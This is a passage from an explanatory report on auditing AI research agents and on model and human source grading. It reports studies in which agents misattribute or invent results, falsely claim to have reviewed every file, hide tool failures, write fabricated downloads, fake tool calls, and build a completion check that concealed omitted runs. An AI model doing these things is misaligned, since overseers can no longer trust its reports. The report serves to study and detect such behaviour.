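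The researchers sampled 256 numbers from 18 papers, and annotators looked for the source of each one in the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The annotators traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were misattributed, meaning the number appeared in the files only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The researchers had deliberately included a high share of easily traced numbers in the sample. After correcting for this, they estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported results were misattributed. Their corrected results imply that between a quarter and a third of all reported results had no proper source.

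In one paper, an agent reported an error of 0.045 for its new method, but the 0.0453 in the files was the standard deviation from a different test. Other agents reported a baseline model's score as their own method's, or the result of a single run as an average over three runs. The police report on Maccabi's fans may contain the same kind of error, if its figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam came from the match in Paris.

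The split between misattribution and invention is less certain than the 81 per cent figure makes it look. The researchers also tested deliberately wrong numbers, made by shifting the last digits of real ones, and 88 per cent of these matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore often match something too, and the annotators would then have labelled it as misattributed. For example, one agent reported 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum circuit, and the match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be coincidence. The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches came from closely related results, such as a baseline run of the same experiment. A number that appears nowhere in the files may not have been invented either, because the agent may have computed it without saving it.

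If agents mostly attach real results to the wrong experiments, developers can have software insert each number from the file that holds it. This would do little about an agent that invents a result and saves it in a file.

### Matching a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that tries to trace each number automatically. It contains no language model and works in three steps.

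It first looks for entries in the result files that round to the reported number. For a number with $d$ decimal places, a recorded value may differ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$. One paper reported an entropy (a measure of disorder) of 0.8749, and the files contained 0.87487. The difference of 0.00003 is within the limit of 0.00005.

It then compares words. Let $C$ be the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ the set of words in the entry's label and file name. The score is

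$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}},$$

which rises with the number of shared words and falls when either text is long and general. The entropy result had a label containing "half_chain_entropy" and scored 0.38, well above the program's threshold of 0.12.

Finally, the program repeats the scoring for ten nearby decoys, in this case from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It certifies the number only if every decoy scores lower. This protects against false matches in files with so many similar results that almost any value could be matched to a plausible label.

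The researchers compared the program with a plain search for the value and with a language model that saw the same extracts as the annotators.

| Check | Accepted, of 158 traceable numbers | Accepted, of 53 unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears somewhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| A language model judges the extracts | about 150 | 19 |
| The program certifies the number | 78 | 7 |

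The plain search is almost useless because it accepts nearly everything. An auditor who finds a report's figure in the working papers learns very little until they know what it measured there. The language model is much better, but it still accepted 19 misattributed numbers.

The program is strict, so it misses many good numbers. On papers held back for a final test, annotators could trace over half of the numbers it did not certify. A failed match is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence of a false claim. People have to do that checking, and Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that tracing claims to evidence has become the main burden of using research agents, now that writing reports takes little effort.

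Checking only a report's main figures can also mislead. The original judge looked at two or three criteria about numbers per paper and rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but the program certified only 14 per cent of that agent's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reported its main results correctly and was careless with the rest. This is still a guess, because they read only 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand and some of those were traceable.

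The annotators were members of the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark. Intelligence reports also contain more prose than measurements, so the program would need major changes to work on them. Agents can still misattribute a sentence in the same way, by applying a true statement about one year or country to another.

### Reports of work the agent did not do

A process claim such as "we reviewed all the files" is often easier to check than a number, because the log lists what the agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. The researchers prompted the agents to report how they had scoped the review, without pressuring them to lie. All the files fitted within each model's input limit, so lack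 of room did not justify skipping any.

The researchers counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 per cent. In their final reports, agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and acknowledged it in 152.

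These numbers give readers reason to doubt a claim of completeness. Agents touched every file in 366 runs. Even if all 366 reports claimed a complete review, only 47 per cent of the 775 such claims would have been true. The researchers chose long, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the share of true claims will be higher on easier jobs.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed 58 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, against 32 per cent for agents that had touched everything. The comparison pools all five jobs, so harder jobs may explain part of this difference. Splitting the work among several agents, as Dimyanoglu did, improved coverage but did not make the reports more candid. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, between 83 and 100 per cent of each model's incomplete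 reviews still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

Agents also misreport when a tool fails. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models tasks they could not complete, for instance because every tool for reading a file was disabled. The share of answers that did not mention the failure ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. When a download was impossible, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it and treated it as the real one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a page of reservation details, although it had not captured the page, and then created two real calendar entries from those details.

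Whether an agent reports a failure honestly depends heavily on how the failure looks. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that never returned a usable answer. Their main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to the same family as the one Dimyanoglu used. With a typical commercial prompt, it never misled the user when the tool returned an error message. When the tool reported success but returned nothing usable, the model sometimes made up a value, passed on a damaged one or gave a false reason for not answering. It did so in 8 per cent of cases when the result was empty and in 45 per cent when the value was blacked out. Dimyanoglu's collector created a similar situation by handing over material as if collection had worked.

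Sethi and colleagues cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also associates a structured policy for reporting evidence with far fewer unsupported claims, but Guo and colleagues got only limited improvement from changing their prompts. Software can also read a fixed field and stop a report after a failure. Such a field might not have stopped the Taiwan report, however, because a collector that returns genuine text on the wrong subject could accurately write "OK".

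### What a log can and cannot establish

A missing log entry shows that an agent skipped a step only if the log is complete. Some systems store subordinate agents' work in separate files, which Smyth and colleagues had to gather before they could count what a team of agents had read. An auditor with only the main agent's log might conclude that a page was skipped when another agent had opened it.

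A log can also be a complete record of what ran without showing that planned work was left out. One agent in Lee and colleagues' study planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program it wrote to launch them. It then built its completion check from the launch list, so the check reported "41/41". Every entry in the log was accurate, and an auditor could find the missing runs only by comparing the log with the original plan.

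A log entry for a file also doesn't prove that the file came from outside. Agents in Guo and colleagues' tests fabricated downloads. The log of such a run could show an agent opening a document with the right name, and the auditor would need to check earlier entries to see that the agent had written it. Agents may also interfere with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. The software should therefore write the log somewhere the agent cannot reach.

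Agents can also open a file without reading much of it. In 18 per cent of the runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines. Where a log stores the returned text, it is worth checking whether that text includes the decisive passage. When agents had received all the lines needed to spot a planted defect, they reported it 83 per cent of the time and omitted it 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they reported it 2 per cent of the time.

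A log does not show what an agent does with the text it receives. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, which studied six deep research agents on 100 tasks chosen as especially error-prone. They found many claims that the retrieved sources did not support. The agents also drew mostly on material from early in the search, even when later results were more relevant, and favoured information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents left 84 per cent of the small groups unused and 74 per cent of the large ones. Favouring repeated information is dangerous in intelligence work, because the one report that contradicts the others is often the diagnostic one.

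These figures measure use indirectly, because Zhan and colleagues counted a group of passages as used if it supported something the agent wrote. An agent that read a contrary report, weighed it and rejected it for good reasons would count as having ignored it. The list of pages opened would be the same whether the agent weighed the report or ignored it. Some logs include the model's explanation for setting a source aside, but that explanation can leave out what influenced the answer.

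## A public archive of AI research with matrices and self-audits

W. Phillip Moore, an infrastructure engineer with about forty years' experience, publishes the notes that his AI agent writes while it checks the claims in his articles. On his site, The Infrastructure Mindset, readers can trace a claim back to the agent's hypotheses, searches, source scorecards, matrices and self-audits. Moore invites them to "check my work" so that they can find his mistakes. He wrote the essay about the research rules he had never put on paper, and his agent wrote the check of Directive 203's nine standards in which it could not parse the PDF. Because the agent wrote these pages, they are working papers and not a run log, but an outsider can still learn a good deal by comparing them.

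### Choe's prompt and Moore's rules

Moore's project grew out of a prompt by Joohn Choe, who writes about intelligence analysis and published it in a Substack post on open-source intelligence for citizens. According to the agent's extract from that post, *R0054/2026-03-31/C001/SRC01/E01* (2026), the prompt tells a model to act as a senior intelligence analyst and meet the nine standards of Directive 203. It also tells the model to trust search results and supplied documents over what it learned in training, and to work out how old its data are. A second extract, *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C001/SRC01/E01* (2026), lists the seven sections of the finished product, which include an analysis of competing hypotheses and an audit of source credibility. Choe's prompt accepts whatever the user asserts. Moore explains in *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?* that he changed this so that the researcher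 can declare some facts as axioms and the agent tests the rest.

Moore kept Choe's "enforcement language". In *The Truth is Out There. Now Go Find It*, he contrasts a request to use calibrated probabilities, which only describes a behaviour, with an order not to use training data to correct search results, which forbids one. Each of his own rules pairs a description with a prohibition. He acknowledges that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he uses, advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do, and that some research suggests prohibitions can backfire. But he thinks they are necessary when a model's default behaviour works against the task. This is plausible, but he bases it on his own experience, not a controlled comparison.

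Moore's prompt has three layers. The first contains twelve rules on what the model may treat as true, how to avoid flattering the researcher, how to handle evidence and how to complete the process. The second is an eleven-step workflow. The agent restates the claim, writes at least three hypotheses, designs searches that could disprove each one, and logs what it finds. It scores every source for reliability, relevance and six kinds of bias, then assesses the sources together and gives a probability on Directive 203's scale. It lists gaps, audits itself, reports its findings with conditions for repeating the research, and archives everything. The third layer sets the output format and cannot override the other two.

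Moore warns that a model will praise a workflow like this and "then quietly skip half of it" when following it conflicts with being agreeable. So his last three rules tell the model to follow every step, log every search and continue even when the first results look conclusive. The model can ignore these rules, which he calls constraints, because they are instructions in a prompt, like the trust scores in Dimyanoglu's system.

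Moore had his agent check this warning and six other claims from a draft of the article, all listed in *R0053 — Prompt Claims* (2026). One of the six was that the AI uses a "researcher profile", a list of the researcher's biases, conflicts of interest and blind spots, to calibrate its analysis and again in its self-audit. The agent rated the warning "very likely" and the profile claim "almost certain". Its only evidence for the profile claim was the prompt's instruction to use the profile. According to *R0053 — 2026-03-31* (2026), nobody had supplied a profile for that run, so the agent had nothing to calibrate with. The two ratings are also hard to reconcile, because if models often skip steps they have agreed to, an instruction in the prompt cannot make it 95 per cent certain that a model follows it.

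### Six matrices

Six matrices from the archive show how much the agent's work varies. They come from five research projects, numbered R0002, R0007, R0028, R0053 and R0054. C001 is a project's first claim. The matrices are not a random sample, and the archive's project numbers reach at least 54, with 14 claims in one project alone. Six matrices therefore cannot show how common any fault is across the archive or whether the agent's work improved over time.

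*R0002/2026-03-13/C001 — ACH Matrix* (2026) is the most detailed of the six. It tests a description of Directive 203, marking strong support with two plus signs and strong contradiction with two minus signs.

| Evidence | Accurate in all details | Right structure, wrong labels | Materially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directive has nine standards | ++ | ++ | −− |
| It has a seven-point scale | + | ++ | −− |
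| The ninth standard is about "effective visual information", not "visual integrity" | −− | ++ | n/a |
| Several sources confirm the structure | + | + | −− |
| The lowest band is "almost no chance", not "remote" | −− | ++ | n/a |

The third and fifth rows are diagnostic because they separate the first two hypotheses. Both are specific enough to check, and the fifth is wrong. Directive 203 gives two terms for every band, and Moore's table in *The Truth is Out There. But How Do You Find It?* correctly lists "remote" as the alternative to "almost no chance". The conclusion still holds without that row, because the ninth standard's label is also wrong. The agent made a smaller mistake by listing the first hypothesis as inconclusive. It had judged the labels inaccurate, so it should have eliminated that hypothesis.

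The correct finding about the ninth standard did not reach Moore's readers. His essay still calls the standard "visual integrity" and explains it as a rule that charts must not mislead, although it links to research from 31 March, more than two weeks after the matrix. One of the checks from that day, *R0052/2026-03-31/C001 — Self-Audit* (2026), includes a note that sources describe the ninth standard differently, but the agent was counting the standards and reported no discrepancies. A reader who saw only the matrix would reasonably assume that Moore had corrected the label.

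Three other matrices each have a single row, labelled "Primary evidence". In *R0007/2026-03-20/C005 — ACH Matrix* (2026) and *R0007/2026-03-20/C009 — ACH Matrix* (2026), the row supports "fully accurate", strongly supports "partially correct" and strongly contradicts "materially wrong". Despite the identical scores, the agent called "fully accurate" inconclusive in C005 and gave it no status in C009. In *R0028/2026-03-26/C003 — ACH Matrix* (2026), the row favours "accurate as stated". The agent's reason, "Evidence supports this assessment", could apply to any claim in the archive.

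One row can be enough for a simple factual claim. For example, a reader can check the claim that Directive 203 has nine standards by opening the directive and counting them. If the chance of counting nine is 99 per cent when the claim is true and 1 per cent when it is false, then counting nine raises the claim's probability from 50 to 99 per cent. A second row quoting a textbook would add almost nothing. In *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C004 — Self-Audit* (2026), the agent applied this reasoning to a claim about the number of rules in Moore's prompt. It treated the prompt file as the only source it needed, which is right for a claim about what the file contains.

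A single row has to identify the evidence, though, and "Primary evidence" does not. It also has to separate the hypotheses clearly. The archive gives its symbols no numeric values, but suppose that two plus signs mean a 90 per cent chance of seeing the evidence and one means 60 per cent. In the two R0007 matrices, starting from even odds between the first two hypotheses, the row would then raise "partially correct" only to

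$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.6} = 60\%.$$

That leaves 40 per cent for "fully accurate", which is too much to drop without comment. If the agent found a specific mistake in the claim, it should have ruled out "fully accurate". A claim with several parts needs a row for each part, so readers can see which one failed.

### Two runs on the same claim

On 31 March 2026, Moore's agent ran the seven R0053 claims twice, both times with Claude Opus 4.6. The first claim was that Choe's prompt is the only published, complete and usable system prompt that gives AI research a full framework for analytical rigour. Both runs rated it "unlikely", or 20 to 45 per cent, with medium confidence.

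The two runs' reasons differed. The first run, in *Joohn Choe's ICD 203 Prompt as the Only Published Analytical Rigor Framework* (2026), used five sources, and its main counterexample was Moore's own prompt. It had found other research prompts on the web but judged none of them really comparable. The second run's *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C001 — Assessment* (2026) used three sources and did not count Moore's prompt. It named three other published frameworks as counterexamples, but its matrix included only one of them, the Deep Research Prompt Framework. It graded that framework's relevance as high, whereas the first run had graded it as medium.

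The first run's counterexample is doubtful because the agent described Moore's prompt as published, yet listed the prompt's publication in a public repository among the events that should trigger a fresh check. If the prompt was not yet public, it could not refute a claim about published prompts. Apart from that prompt, the agent found nothing it considered comparable in the first run.

The second run's counterexample depends on what counts as a full framework for analytical rigour. The agent acknowledged that Choe's prompt might be unique under a narrow definition limited to intelligence standards. In *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C001 — Self-Audit* (2026), it answered "No" to whether it had defined the term before searching, but still rated that part of the audit "low risk". Both runs reached the same verdict, but either could have reversed it by treating one source differently.

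The rating does not follow from the second run's matrix either. In *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C001 — ACH Matrix* (2026), only the row about the Deep Research framework contradicts the hypothesis that Choe's prompt is the only one. The agent marked that hypothesis as eliminated, so the claim's probability should be near zero, not 20 to 45 per cent. The run's summary, *R0053/2026-03-31-02* (2026), gives the same range for the hypothesis that the prompt is published but not unique, but that hypothesis should be close to certain because both alternatives were eliminated.

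Five of the seven ratings stayed the same between the two runs. The table also includes R0054, a later project that retested five of the claims in the same words and two in new words.

| Claim | R0053, first run | R0053, second run | R0054 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choe's prompt is the only one of its kind | 20–45% | 20–45% | 55–80% (reworded) |
| 2. Models treat requirements without prohibitions as suggestions | 55–80% | 45–55% | 80–95% (reworded) |
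| 3. Models agree to a workflow, then skip half | 80–95% | 80–95% | 80–95% |
| 4. The prompt has twelve rules in four groups | 95–99% | 95–99% | 95–99% |
| 5. The method allows both axioms and tested claims | 95–99% | 95–99% | 95–99% |
| 6. The output format is separate from the method | 80–95% | 95–99% | 95–99% |
| 7. The AI uses the researcher profile | 95–99% | 95–99% | 95–99% |

Most of the agreement is on claims about the prompt's own text, which are easy to check, but even among these the sixth rating changed. The first run included the observation that one step of the workflow sets requirements for the report, so the method and the format are not fully separate. The second run omitted this and expressed more confidence. The seventh rating was the same in all three runs even though the R0053 runs had no profile to use, which shows that an agent can repeat the same mistake.

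The totals in the summaries also need checking. The second run's summary lists 104 search results, but its self-audit lists 20 for each of three claims and one for each of the other four, a total of 64. Not every mismatch is an error. The first run's claims list 22 sources in total and its summary lists 16, but Moore's prompt appears under five claims and one company's blog under three. Counting each of them once reduces the 22 to 16.

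### A reworded claim

The agent rated the first claim "likely" in R0054 after rating it "unlikely" in both R0053 runs, but Moore had changed the claim in between, so the ratings don't show that the agent changed its mind. The original claim was that Choe's prompt was the only published prompt of its kind. In *R0054 — Prompt Claims v2* (2026), the claim is that it was "one of the first and most complete". In the second R0053 run, the agent had suggested this wording and said it would make the claim accurate.

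The new claim is easier to satisfy. If Choe's prompt were the only one, it would automatically be among the first and most complete, so

$$P(\text{only one}) \le P(\text{one of the first and most complete}).$$

A rise from 20–45 to 55–80 per cent fits this inequality and gives no information about how much ratings vary by chance. According to *R0054/2026-03-31/C001 — Claim Definition* (2026), the agent also now had Moore's researcher profile, which the R0053 runs had lacked. Even the five unchanged claims are therefore not an exact repeat.

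The second claim became a different kind of claim, because its new wording includes a report that detailed instructions gave inconsistent results until explicit constraints were added. In the article, Moore presents this as his own experience. Published research can make the report believable, but only records of his trials could confirm it. The agent rated the whole claim "very likely".

R0054's verdict on Choe's prompt depends on one row of *R0054/2026-03-31/C001 — ACH Matrix* (2026). The row concerns AI-Researcher, an automated research system that launched in March 2025, before Choe's public post. Without that row, "claim accurate" and "partially correct" have identical scores. The agent reasoned that Choe's framework cannot be "one of the first" if others exist, but the phrase allows for others. AI-Researcher is also a weak competitor. In *R0054/2026-03-31/C001 — Assessment* (2026),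 the agent graded its relevance as medium because it writes academic papers and does not implement Directive 203.

The row also depends on when Choe published, and the sources disagree. R0054's scorecard for the post, *R0054/2026-03-31/C001/SRC01* (2026), dates it to about 3 March 2026. The scorecard from the second R0053 run, *R0053/2026-03-31-02/C001/SRC01* (2026), lists the date as "Unknown", and Moore's two articles cite the post as from 2024. If 2024 is right, Choe came before AI-Researcher and the deciding row is false. An earlier version was also paywalled on Patreon, and the agent listed its date as unknown. Both scorecards rate the post's reliability and relevance as high. Those ratings are reasonable for what the prompt contains, since Choe wrote it, but they don't help establish who came first.

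Moore's article uses the reworded claim but cites R0053, which tested the old one. *Methodology*, his list of research for each article, also omits R0054. A reader who follows the link to check that Choe's prompt is "one of the first" finds a different sentence, rated "unlikely".

### A search that missed a known prompt

The same article cites another project, R0049, to support the claim about Choe. Its reference describes R0049 as a scan of published prompts that found no complete framework. One of the scan's logs, *S04 — ICD 203 AI Prompts Search Log* (2026), covers a search for prompts that implement Directive 203. The agent accounted for ten results. It selected AI-Researcher and rejected nine, mostly copies of the directive and papers on human analysts, and concluded there was a "complete absence" of such prompts.

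The log is dated 31 March 2026, the same day as R0054, which describes Choe's prompt as public for about four weeks. Even with the date in doubt, Moore notes in his article that he had looked for the prompt's licence by 12 March. The log's conclusion was therefore false, and Moore could have spotted the error at once, because Choe's prompt had started his project.

The search may have been run exactly as logged. Its query was for a published system prompt, research methodology and analytical rigour, while Choe's title refers to a "copy and paste war" and "citizen OSINT" (open-source intelligence). Moore's method addresses such differences in vocabulary by having the agent work out what other communities call the same thing before it searches. Neither of the two queries in the log uses the term OSINT.

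The log accounts for only ten results, so it is also unclear what the second query returned. Another R0049 log, *R0049/2026-03-31/Q001-S02 — Search Log* (2026), is better in this respect because it gives a total of 20 results across two searches. If the first log had listed all its results, it could have supported the claim that none of them contained such a prompt, but not a claim about the whole web. The search missed its one known target, so its failure to find others is weak evidence that Choe was early or unusual.

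### One self-audit, line by line

Moore's self-audit borrows four areas from ROBIS, a tool medical researchers use to check systematic reviews for bias: the criteria for including sources, the search, the evaluation and the synthesis. He added a fifth after an agent followed every step but described a man as a panellist when the source placed him in the audience. There, the agent is supposed to reread each cited source and compare it with the assessment.

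*R0054/2026-03-31/C001 — Self-Audit* (2026) contains 17 answers about the claim that Choe's prompt is among the first and most complete.

| Question | Agent's answer | Could an outsider confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria defined before searching? | Yes | Only with a time-stamped log |
| Criteria applied consistently? | Yes | Open to dispute |
| Several search strategies? | Yes | Yes, from the search logs |
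| Searches aimed at each hypothesis? | Yes | Partly, from the queries |
| All results accounted for? | Yes, 20 | Yes, by counting |
| Varied sources? | Partial | Yes, from the source list |
| All sources scored the same way? | Yes | Yes, from the scorecards |
| Evidence classified consistently? | Yes | Yes, from the extracts |
| Matrix applied? | Yes | Only that it exists |
| Diagnostic value analysed? | Yes | Only that the analysis exists |
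| Fair hearing for every hypothesis? | Yes | No |
| Contrary evidence included? | Yes | Only that some is there |
| Confidence fits the evidence? | Yes | Not from one claim |
| Gaps acknowledged? | Yes | Yes, from the assessment |
| Prompt covers nine standards? | Match | Yes, from Choe's post |
| Prompt once behind a paywall? | Match | Yes, from Choe's post |
| AI-Researcher launched in March 2025? | Match | Yes, from its own page |

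The easiest answers to confirm are mostly about paperwork. An outsider can see that the agent made a matrix and analysed its diagnostic value, but the audit omits that the agent misread "one of the first" in that analysis. The answer on consistent criteria is also doubtful, because the agent set out to look for published system prompts but then used AI-Researcher, a whole automated system, as its only competitor. The answer on contrary evidence is true but incomplete, because the second R0053 run had named three other frameworks and none of them appears in R0054's assessment of the claim.

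Testing whether the agent's confidence fits the evidence requires many claims. Someone would have to collect claims that the agent rated "likely", determine whether each was true, and check whether between 55 and 80 per cent were.

In the last three lines, the agent was supposed to return to its sources. Its entry for AI-Researcher begins "Search results confirmed", so it compared the assessment with search results instead of rereading the source. The tool counts in *R0054/2026-03-31* (2026) suggest a similar problem across the whole run. The agent fetched pages six times, but its three claims about the outside world list nine sources between them. Even allowing for duplicates, six fetches are too few to open every source twice. The agent could have reread text it had already received, but not a page it had never opened.

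The paywall line may not be an exact quotation. The agent quoted the post as saying that the prompt came from a "previously paywalled Patreon article", but the second R0053 run quoted the same post as describing the source as "an article that's now free". Both phrases may be in the post, or one may be a summary that the agent presented as a quotation. Searching the post for each phrase would settle this.

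The agent sometimes criticises its own work. In *R0052/2026-03-31/C002 — Self-Audit* (2026), which concerns whether anyone had combined these frameworks before Moore, it rated the risk of confirmation bias as high because Moore would benefit from the answer. But it found no discrepancy in the eleven comparisons with sources across that audit and the three others that include such comparisons. This could be correct, since even if one comparison in ten contained a real mismatch, a perfect checker would find none in eleven about 31 per cent of the time. Moore could test whether the agent can catch such errors by planting one, such as listing an audience member as a panellist, and running the audit again.

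## Source grades given by people and by models

Moore's agent graded the relevance of the same prompt framework as medium in one run and high in another, so even a grade that a system actually assigned can be of little use. A grade is useful only if another competent grader would give roughly the same one and the report relies less on sources with poor grades.

### Army officers and the Admiralty scales

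The US Army's manual told officers to judge the letter and the digit of an Admiralty grade separately, but in one Army field exercise they usually gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. Matching pairs made up 87 per cent of the grades given, and B2 alone made up 74 per cent. Fewer than half of the reports had any grades. These figures come from a 1968 paper by Baker, McKendry and Mace, which *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarizes.

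There could be a good reason for this pattern. Samet points out that when an officer knows only where a report came from, the best guess at its accuracy is the source's reliability, so reports from a "usually reliable" source would naturally be graded "probably true". Irwin and Mandel, who reviewed the system in 2019, suspect instead that graders choose B2 as the easiest grade to defend, because it marks a report as useful without making them look overconfident.

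Baker and Mace later compared grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the school's answers. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15 per cent of the time, and their digits about 49 per cent. A flow chart that broke the decision into simple questions did not improve their grades.

Samet tested 37 Army captains who had nearly finished their intelligence training. He told them one half of a grade and asked how likely each value of the other half was. Ten treated the two halves as unrelated, as the manual required, and the other 27 expected them to match. When he asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not judge the two independently.

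He also asked how likely a report with each grade was to be true. The captains ranked the 25 combinations in much the same order, but their estimates varied widely. "Fairly reliable" meant a 40 per cent chance of being true to one captain and 80 per cent to another. The digit affected their estimates much more than the letter did. An E1 report comes from an unreliable source but is confirmed by others. On average, the captains gave it a 75 per cent chance of being true, and gave an A5 report only 38 per cent.

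More recent results are less clear about which half of the grade matters more. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate information by its grade alone. The analysts thought E1 information slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but saw no clear difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. In all three pairs, they rated the information from the better source as more trustworthy. The researchers also tested 175 people without intelligence training, who gave broadly similar answers. An AI report that prints "C1" next to a source therefore leaves much of the interpretation to its readers, unless it also explains how the grade affected the judgment.

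### Model ratings of news sites

Language models can usually recognize an unreliable news site. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three models' ratings of news sites with those of two rating services, NewsGuard and Media Bias Fact Check. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 per cent of the sites it considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini misclassified 33 per cent of them. On 977 sites that Media Bias Fact Check also covers, the models agreed with over 90 per cent of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings but agreed less often on the sites in between.

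An error rate of 33 per cent on reliable sites matters because most sources in a typical report are probably reliable. Suppose a report cites 18 reliable sites and 2 unreliable ones, and the model flags 90 per cent of the unreliable sites and 33 per cent of the reliable ones. It will flag about eight sites, six of them reliable.

We can infer little from these results about how models grade unknown sites. The rating services cover outlets that have already been assessed, and a model's training data may have included those assessments or arguments about the outlets. Intelligence reports often depend on a provincial newspaper, a company register or an anonymous channel that nobody has rated, and the model can then judge the source only by how the page looks.

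Source grades that match a rating service's also reflect that service's criteria. Media Bias Fact Check considers a site's traffic and age, so a small new site can get a lower credibility rating for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A site's rating can also supply at most the letter grade for the source's reliability, which doesn't show whether a particular story on the site is true.

### Model ratings of bias in medical trials

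Medicine is a better field for testing models because medical researchers publish their grades and name the studies they graded. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, has a tool for rating a clinical trial's risk of bias. Reviewers consider, for example, how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether results are missing, then rate the risk as low, high or something in between. The original tool dates from 2011, and a more demanding version, RoB 2, dates from 2019.

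In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials. They compared its overall risk-of-bias ratings with those in Cochrane reviews, all of which used the 2011 tool.

| Cochrane reviewers' rating | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: uncertain | ChatGPT: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
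| Uncertain | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 30 | 75 |

The ratings match in 7 + 3 + 28 = 38 trials, or 50.7 per cent. Some of those matches would occur by luck. If ChatGPT had dealt out its 24 "low", 21 "uncertain" and 30 "high" ratings at random, the expected share of matches would be

$$p_e = \frac{12 \times 24 + 10 \times 21 + 53 \times 30}{75^2} = 37.1\%.$$

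Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the raters achieved. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.507 - 0.371}{1 - 0.371} \approx 0.22.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. ChatGPT did only slightly better than chance. It was at a disadvantage because Cochrane's reviewers could use the whole trial report and other documents.

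Rose and colleagues also ran every trial through ChatGPT a second time, with nothing else changed. The two runs gave the same overall rating for 74.7 per cent of trials, a kappa of 0.62. Their ratings agreed with each other far more than with the reviewers' ratings.

### When the human graders disagree

A low kappa doesn't show that the model is at fault, because experienced reviewers also disagree with one another. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from early 2025 on 100 trials for each version of the tool. Their kappas with the published ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the 2011 version and from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites an earlier finding that experienced reviewers using RoB 2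 reached a kappa of only 0.16 with one another. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers regraded 46 trials, and their agreed ratings differed significantly from Cochrane's.

The fairest test of a model's grades also measures how often two groups of people agree. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, took 50 trials that earlier reviews had graded with RoB 2. Three of the researchers regraded the trials without seeing the original ratings and settled their differences by discussion. ChatGPT-o3 also graded them. The researchers' overall ratings matched the original reviewers' in 54 per cent of trials. The model's matched the researchers' in 46 per cent and the original reviewers' in 36 per cent. The model therefore agreed with the original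 reviewers less often than the researchers did, by 18 percentage points, but the researchers themselves fell 46 points short of full agreement.

The model also graded more harshly, rating 34 per cent of the trials as high risk, against 22 per cent for the researchers and 12 per cent for the original reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues saw the same tendency on RoB 2. In Rose and colleagues' test, however, ChatGPT-4o was more lenient, giving a lower risk rating to 25 of the 53 trials that reviewers considered high risk. An auditor therefore can't correct a model's grades by shifting them all one step.

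The models graded harshly partly because they had not opened some documents. One part of the tool covers whether researchers reported only the results they liked, which a grader can check by comparing the trial report with the protocol written beforehand. Nyrhi and colleagues found that the models failed to fetch public protocols even when the prompt told them to and they had correctly identified the registration number. The models then marked some trials down because no protocol was available. Those grades reflect the failed search rather than the quality of the trial, and an auditor could detect the failure in a run log.

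### How a grader who never reads can score well

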